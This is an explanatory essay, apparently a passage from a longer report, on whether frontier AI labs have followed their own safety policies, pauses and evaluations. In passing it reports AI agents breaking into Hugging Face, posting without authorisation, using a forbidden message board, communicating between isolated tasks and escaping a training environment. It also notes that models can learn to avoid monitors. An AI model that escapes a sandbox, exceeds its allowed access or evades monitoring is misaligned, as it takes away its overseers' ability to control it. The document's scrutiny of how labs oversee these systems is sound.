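A model may also respond to the procedure itself. A model in training can learn to avoid a monitor, so a lab would have to keep testing a safeguard after it had been shown to work. Michigan's hospitals did not have this problem with infections, because chlorhexidine works just as well on a patient whose unit has been using it all year.

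## Whether AI labs have kept to their own procedures

Nobody has run a trial in which some AI labs adopt a stop rule and others don't, and there are too few labs to make one worthwhile. The evidence is a small number of decisions, mostly described by the companies that made them. The questions to ask about each decision are whether there was a rule, whether the company followed it when that meant giving something up, whether it changed the rule first, and whether anyone outside the company could tell.

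### OpenAI's board, and the one it shared with Microsoft

In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17 four of them dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors left the board.

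The directors had the authority and used it, with serious consequences, but they couldn't keep their decision in place. They had given almost no public reasons for it, so employees had little to weigh against the risk of losing the company.

People still dispute whether Altman's dismissal was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that this made it very hard for directors to know how well those processes worked.

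OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this, then confirmed that it had run small tests before the board reviewed them.

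Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

OpenAI's answer rests mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI never published in full. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that they rejected the former directors' claims and had found Altman forthcoming.

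These events happened before OpenAI adopted its first frontier safety policy in December 2023, and its board has changed since. But if Hagey's account is right, even the directors learned that someone had skipped a safety approval only through a chance conversation.

### Tests that ran short or late

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was an early test of OpenAI's new policy. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company did run the tests, so it may not have broken the rule, but if a rule requires tests without allowing enough time for them, a company can easily comply with it while testing poorly.

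Anthropic has published some of its own lapses. In October 2024, after reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic listed four:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, without first updating the policy.
- Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test like that can make a model look less dangerous than it is.
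- It hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. The margin was meant to give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level, measured as a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and missing a deadline by three days is trivial. In response, it extended the deadline from three months to six, replaced the sixfold margin with a looser requirement for informal estimates, and promised to track the gaps in its testing more systematically. Anthropic argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. But when a company doubles a deadline it has missed, outsiders can't easily tell whether the original rule needed fixing or the company wanted to avoid a reasonable constraint.

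Few people outside Anthropic could have discovered the late evaluations, so the company deserves some credit for reporting them. A lab that admits errors can look worse than one that hides them, as with the hospital teams Edmondson studied.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), xAI had committed to publishing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The paper also reports that Grok 4 scored above the limits for hacking ability in xAI's draft policy. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those limits.

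### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the competitor's.

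OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards prevent less harm once a similar model is available without them. This is true of some risks, such as help with making a weapon, because a criminal will use whichever model refuses least. It is a much weaker reason to relax safeguards against a model escaping its sandbox, because a competitor's lack of safeguards doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to break into someone's servers.

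Anthropic's earlier policy, as GovAI summarises it, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it won't commit to following alone.

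Anthropic's main argument for changing the rule is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so by its own account it changed the rule before it had become too hard to keep.

Anthropic gave three further reasons in a post explaining the change. First, it couldn't tell with confidence whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research institute RAND had described its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible".

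The first reason is a good argument for changing how the threshold works, but a weak one for dropping the promise to pause. Under OpenAI's default-to-pause rule, for example, work stops until someone has resolved the uncertainty. The third reason is harder to answer, because a company that promised an impossible level of security would in effect have promised to stop indefinitely.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. One careless competitor at the frontier would therefore end both requirements. The first requirement also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and every week of delay shortens that lead.

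Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a TIME interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the revised policy as replacing hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He still prefers that Anthropic revise the policy openly rather than silently breach it later or quietly change it just before a release.

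Anthropic had previously made smaller changes shortly before a release. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic recorded the change and argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to bypass a model's refusals than to steal its weights. That may be right, but a company about to release a model is poorly placed to judge whether it is.

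The same release is also some of the best evidence that the old policy changed what Anthropic did. The company wasn't certain that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It says the policy had pushed it to build better filters for such requests, and that the burden was reasonable. We can't know whether Anthropic would have followed the policy if the burden had been too great, because it withdrew the policy first.

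Google DeepMind also loosened its policy, in September 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, the new version allows the company to justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. It also replaces the names of the councils that approve response plans with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues worry that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for all. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's opposing view that fixed thresholds disadvantage a careful company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both could be true, which is an argument for a common rule that companies can't relax on their own.

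### Marks for what the policies promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the frontier safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions. They marked each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

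Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossibly strict standard isn't the only reason for the low scores.

The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest on escalation procedures, at 75%, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic, xAI and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 scored 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. The highest score for a clear promise to halt development if safeguards fall short was 50%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all received it, although xAI promised only that it "may" shut a system down.

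These marks are based on companies' documents and don't directly measure conduct, so a company can score well for detailed promises that it breaks. A careful company will score badly if it publishes little. OpenAI came second overall with 33%, about seven months before its models broke into Hugging Face. It received 90% for having an advisory committee on safety, although its leaders can decide without it. Anthropic's marks are for the version of its policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

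The grading also involves judgement. AI Lab Watch, another project that scores AI companies on safety, gave Meta 5% overall, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. The scores differ mainly because AI Lab Watch counts research and other conduct as well as the policy's wording. The paper also discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's policy, which came third.

The marks are mainly useful for showing that many of these promises are so vague that they would be hard to break. A company that says it will pause "as appropriate" has kept its word whatever it does. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for violating its own published framework, which should make firm promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

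### Why the labs paused in 2026

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model at the Critical level of risk, a rule that seemed to call for a pause. In August it decided that Astra might have reached that level and announced a two-week pause.

That response seems to follow OpenAI's own procedure, but only loosely. Astra work that met the new security requirements continued while a significant number of other workloads waited. OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't strictly apply because its evidence was still preliminary. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company also says it is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, so the rule was already under revision when it first disrupted OpenAI's work.

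OpenAI gave slightly different reasons for acting. It named the Hugging Face incident and Astra as the developments that had added urgency to its work on safeguards. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underlined the need for them.

OpenAI was also under other pressure to pause. It faced legal demands from several states, and four senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had already left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration about delaying Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

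Commercial pressure is harder to interpret. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that rival companies rarely hold back, especially when, like OpenAI and Anthropic, they are competing for market dominance before selling shares to the public. On that view, any pause signals real concern. But a company preparing to sell shares also has good reason to avoid another incident like the Hugging Face one. OpenAI says securing its research environments came at "great cost" but gives no figure, and it could keep selling its existing models throughout.

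Toner, the former director, viewed the August pause favourably. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. The reason for a pause may not matter much for the public's immediate safety, but it helps predict whether the company will stop again when nobody is watching.

Anthropic's pauses are poor evidence that its written policy works, because the policy apparently didn't require them. In April 2026 Anthropic had added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November Amodei described the leading companies as often only a few months apart, so Anthropic's duty to delay when far ahead probably didn't apply. The delay in pre-training is therefore better evidence about the company's leaders than about its procedures. They announced it on the same day that Amodei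 proposed letting regulators block training, and the delay also supported his proposal.

Anthropic's public statements in August were also difficult to interpret. On August 14 it said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and the pause very likely overlapped with the period the first statement covered. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because pausing some environments is not the same as pausing a model, but readers of the first statement would probably not have guessed that Anthropic had paused any training environments.

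### What would tell the explanations apart

A stop that follows a public disaster is weak evidence of good procedures, because almost any company would stop something. Suppose a lab with working procedures would stop something after such an event 95% of the time, and a lab that responds only to pressure would do so 90% of the time. An observer who thinks a lab is equally likely to be either kind should raise the probability that it has working procedures only from 50% to about 51% after seeing it stop something.

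A lab's stops are stronger evidence of how it treats warnings when nobody outside asked for them. Suppose one lab stops work for 60% of the serious warnings that only its staff know about, and another for 10%. An observer studying one of them starts out thinking it is equally likely to be either. If the observer could pick one such warning at random and found that the lab had stopped, their estimate that it is the first lab should rise from 50% to 86%.

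But labs choose which of these stops to publish. If the second lab had ten private warnings, it would have at least one stop to report about 65% of the time. An observer who learns only that a lab stopped at least once should therefore put the probability at about 61%.

The table lists other observations that would help, with what the companies' record shows.

| Observation | What it would suggest | Record in 2026 |
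|---|---|---|
| The lab stops before any outside disclosure | It responded to the problem rather than the publicity | Anthropic's April freeze; OpenAI's pauses of its long-task model and, in September, of frontier training |
| A written rule leads an on-call engineer to order the stop | Procedures work without an executive | The companies rarely say who gave the order |
| A similar warning leads to a similar stop under deadline pressure | The rule holds when it is inconvenient | OpenAI's hacking test continued after the June 27 alert |
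| Work resumes under conditions the lab wrote before it stopped | Evidence set the date | The labs set many of the conditions after stopping |
| The rule survives a costly stop | The lab accepts the cost | OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August |

OpenAI must have paused its long-task model before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, because it wrote on July 20 that it had restored access several weeks earlier. Publicity about the attack therefore can't explain the pause. The model's unauthorised post was already visible on GitHub, but OpenAI doesn't report any outside complaints. Only a limited number of staff were using the model, though, so the pause probably disrupted little work. In the same few months, other OpenAI staff saw agents using a forbidden message board and let the work go on.

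Anthropic's month-long freeze in April was probably more expensive, and it came before the summer's disclosures. But the public learned of it only at the end of August, when Anthropic was explaining its own break-ins and had a strong incentive to mention earlier precautions.

The September pause is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company's own monitoring caught the escape that led to it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* shows that staff used the pause for testing, among other things. Their test agents found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, much as the agents in the July attack had done. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then, so a sceptic can still say that it had no real choice. A similar response under less scrutiny would be much more convincing.

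Outsiders still have little direct evidence of whether AI labs follow their own procedures. The Straits Times reports that even METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether those procedures made anything safer. Evaluators working inside a lab could reveal more from its log of alerts if they were allowed to publish how many serious warnings ended in a stop and how many did not.
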